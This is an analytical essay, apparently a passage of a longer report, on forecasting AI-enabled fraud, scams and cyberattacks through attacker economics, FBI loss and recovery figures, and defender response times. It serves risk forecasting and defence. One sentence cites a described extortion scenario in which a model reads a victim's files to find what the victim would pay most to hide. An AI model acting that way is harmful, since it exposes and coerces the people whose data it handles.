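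People also introduce errors when they copy forecasts. The Nation's *The rising risk of Synthetic Identity Frauds* (2024) reports that Deloitte expects synthetic identity fraud to cause at least $40 billion in losses by 2027. The article takes that amount and date from the AI forecast and applies them to synthetic identity fraud, which has a separate forecast.

A bank still needs an estimate of total losses to decide how much money to set aside, and it can build that estimate as a range from several fraud types, each with its own limit. But a forecast of which attack comes next has to start from the individual attack.

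### Attackers the method does not fit

The procedure suits attackers who want money and can try again after a failure. Herley limits his analysis to financially motivated crime and points out that many other attackers are finished once they gain access. For example, someone who wants to embarrass a politician needs only the password to an email account. They don't have to recruit a mule or launder a payout, so they skip the stage that limits most bank fraud.

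Carlini and colleagues also restrict their economic model to attackers who want money, and argue that states attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need. If so, cheaper labour would change little for those states. The argument is weaker for routine work, since even a well-funded agency has limited staff. The cost side of the procedure can still be useful for states, because an influence campaign buys the same phone codes as a fraudster. An analyst can therefore price a thousand fake accounts without knowing what the campaign is worth to its sponsor.

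An ideological group doesn't need its attempts to make money, so its budget limits how many it can make. With $10,000, it can make ten attempts at $1,000 each or 100 at $100 each. A lower cost per attempt therefore always lets it make more attempts, including ones that no profit-seeker would make.

For a single catastrophic act, the number of people able to try can matter more than the cost of trying. Suppose one person in 100,000 would want to carry out such an act. If 1,000 people have the skill, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI gave ten million people the skill, the expected number would be 100, even if each attempt cost as much as before. This arithmetic assumes that the newcomers are as willing as the experts and have the same access to materials. Neither assumption can be tested with fraud data.

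Rare acts also involve too few attempts to measure a success rate reliably. Fraudsters and lenders both learn from thousands of refusals. After 100 failed attempts at something catastrophic, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. A payment app can afford to lose $25,000 while it learns, but a defender against a catastrophe who waits for the first success before responding will respond too late.

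### Carrying the lessons into cyberattacks and scams

Cyberattacks and scams for money are closer to account-opening fraud, and the case for using the same method is fairly strong. Carlini and colleagues' formula for the value of a cyberattack has much the same parts as the calculation for a fake account. They also note that an AI model's unreliability matters little to an attacker, because if its mistakes make 10 percent of attempts fail, the attack loses only about 10 percent of its value.

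The FBI's figures also fit the idea of a limiting factor. AI has made convincing emails almost free, yet losses from business email compromise have hardly changed. Getting the stolen money out is still difficult. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, stopped $679 million of $1.16 billion in 2025, or 58 percent, according to Security Point Break (2026).

Freezing one account can also help stop a later theft. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank, already warned, questioned the transfer in time for a recall.

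The 58 percent figure covers only 3,900 cases, which averaged almost $300,000 each, so it is far too high an estimate of cash-out losses for ordinary scams. The money frozen in those cases was about 3 percent of all reported losses.

Investment fraud, where losses nearly doubled in two years, is easier to cash out. Cryptocurrency was involved in $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion lost in 2025, and a bank can't simply recall a cryptocurrency payment. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams with trafficked people as forced labour. Agents should make the most difference in attacks like these, which need weeks of conversation and are easy to cash out. The comparison is only suggestive, since rising cryptocurrency prices and better reporting could also have raised the losses.

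AI may change the payout and success rate of these crimes more than their cost, and a forecast that assumes it only makes labour cheaper would miss this. A lender limits how much credit a synthetic identity can draw, but a scam victim can lose a lifetime's savings. Carlini and colleagues describe extortion in which a model reads a victim's files and finds what that person would pay most to keep private.

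The average complaint about government impersonation involved $24,600. If better-tailored lies raised that by 10 percent, the scammer would gain about $2,460 per victim, or about 450 hours' pay at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. Labour spent on people who never pay would reduce this gain, but nobody publishes how many such people there are.

Defenders also differ in how quickly they can respond. A lender sees every application and can change its checks in a week, while a retired person gets one scam call and has no earlier ones to learn from. Software with few users may have nobody to fix it, so the response delay, which determined the result of the worked forecast, could be indefinite.

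In cyberattacks, the attacker's income is also a poor measure of the harm. Victims reported $32.3 million in ransomware losses in 2025, but that figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. An attack that earns a criminal $10,000 can close a hospital for a week, so a scheme that roughly breaks even may still deserve the most attention.

The method applies to other kinds of misuse better than the numbers from synthetic identity fraud do. An analyst forecasting scams should run the calculation twice, once with cheaper labour and once with a higher success rate and payout. The analyst should also replace the lender's response time with that of whoever can stop the payment, usually a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange. Forecasts for cyberattacks need a separate estimate of the damage to victims, because a profit forecast doesn't include it.
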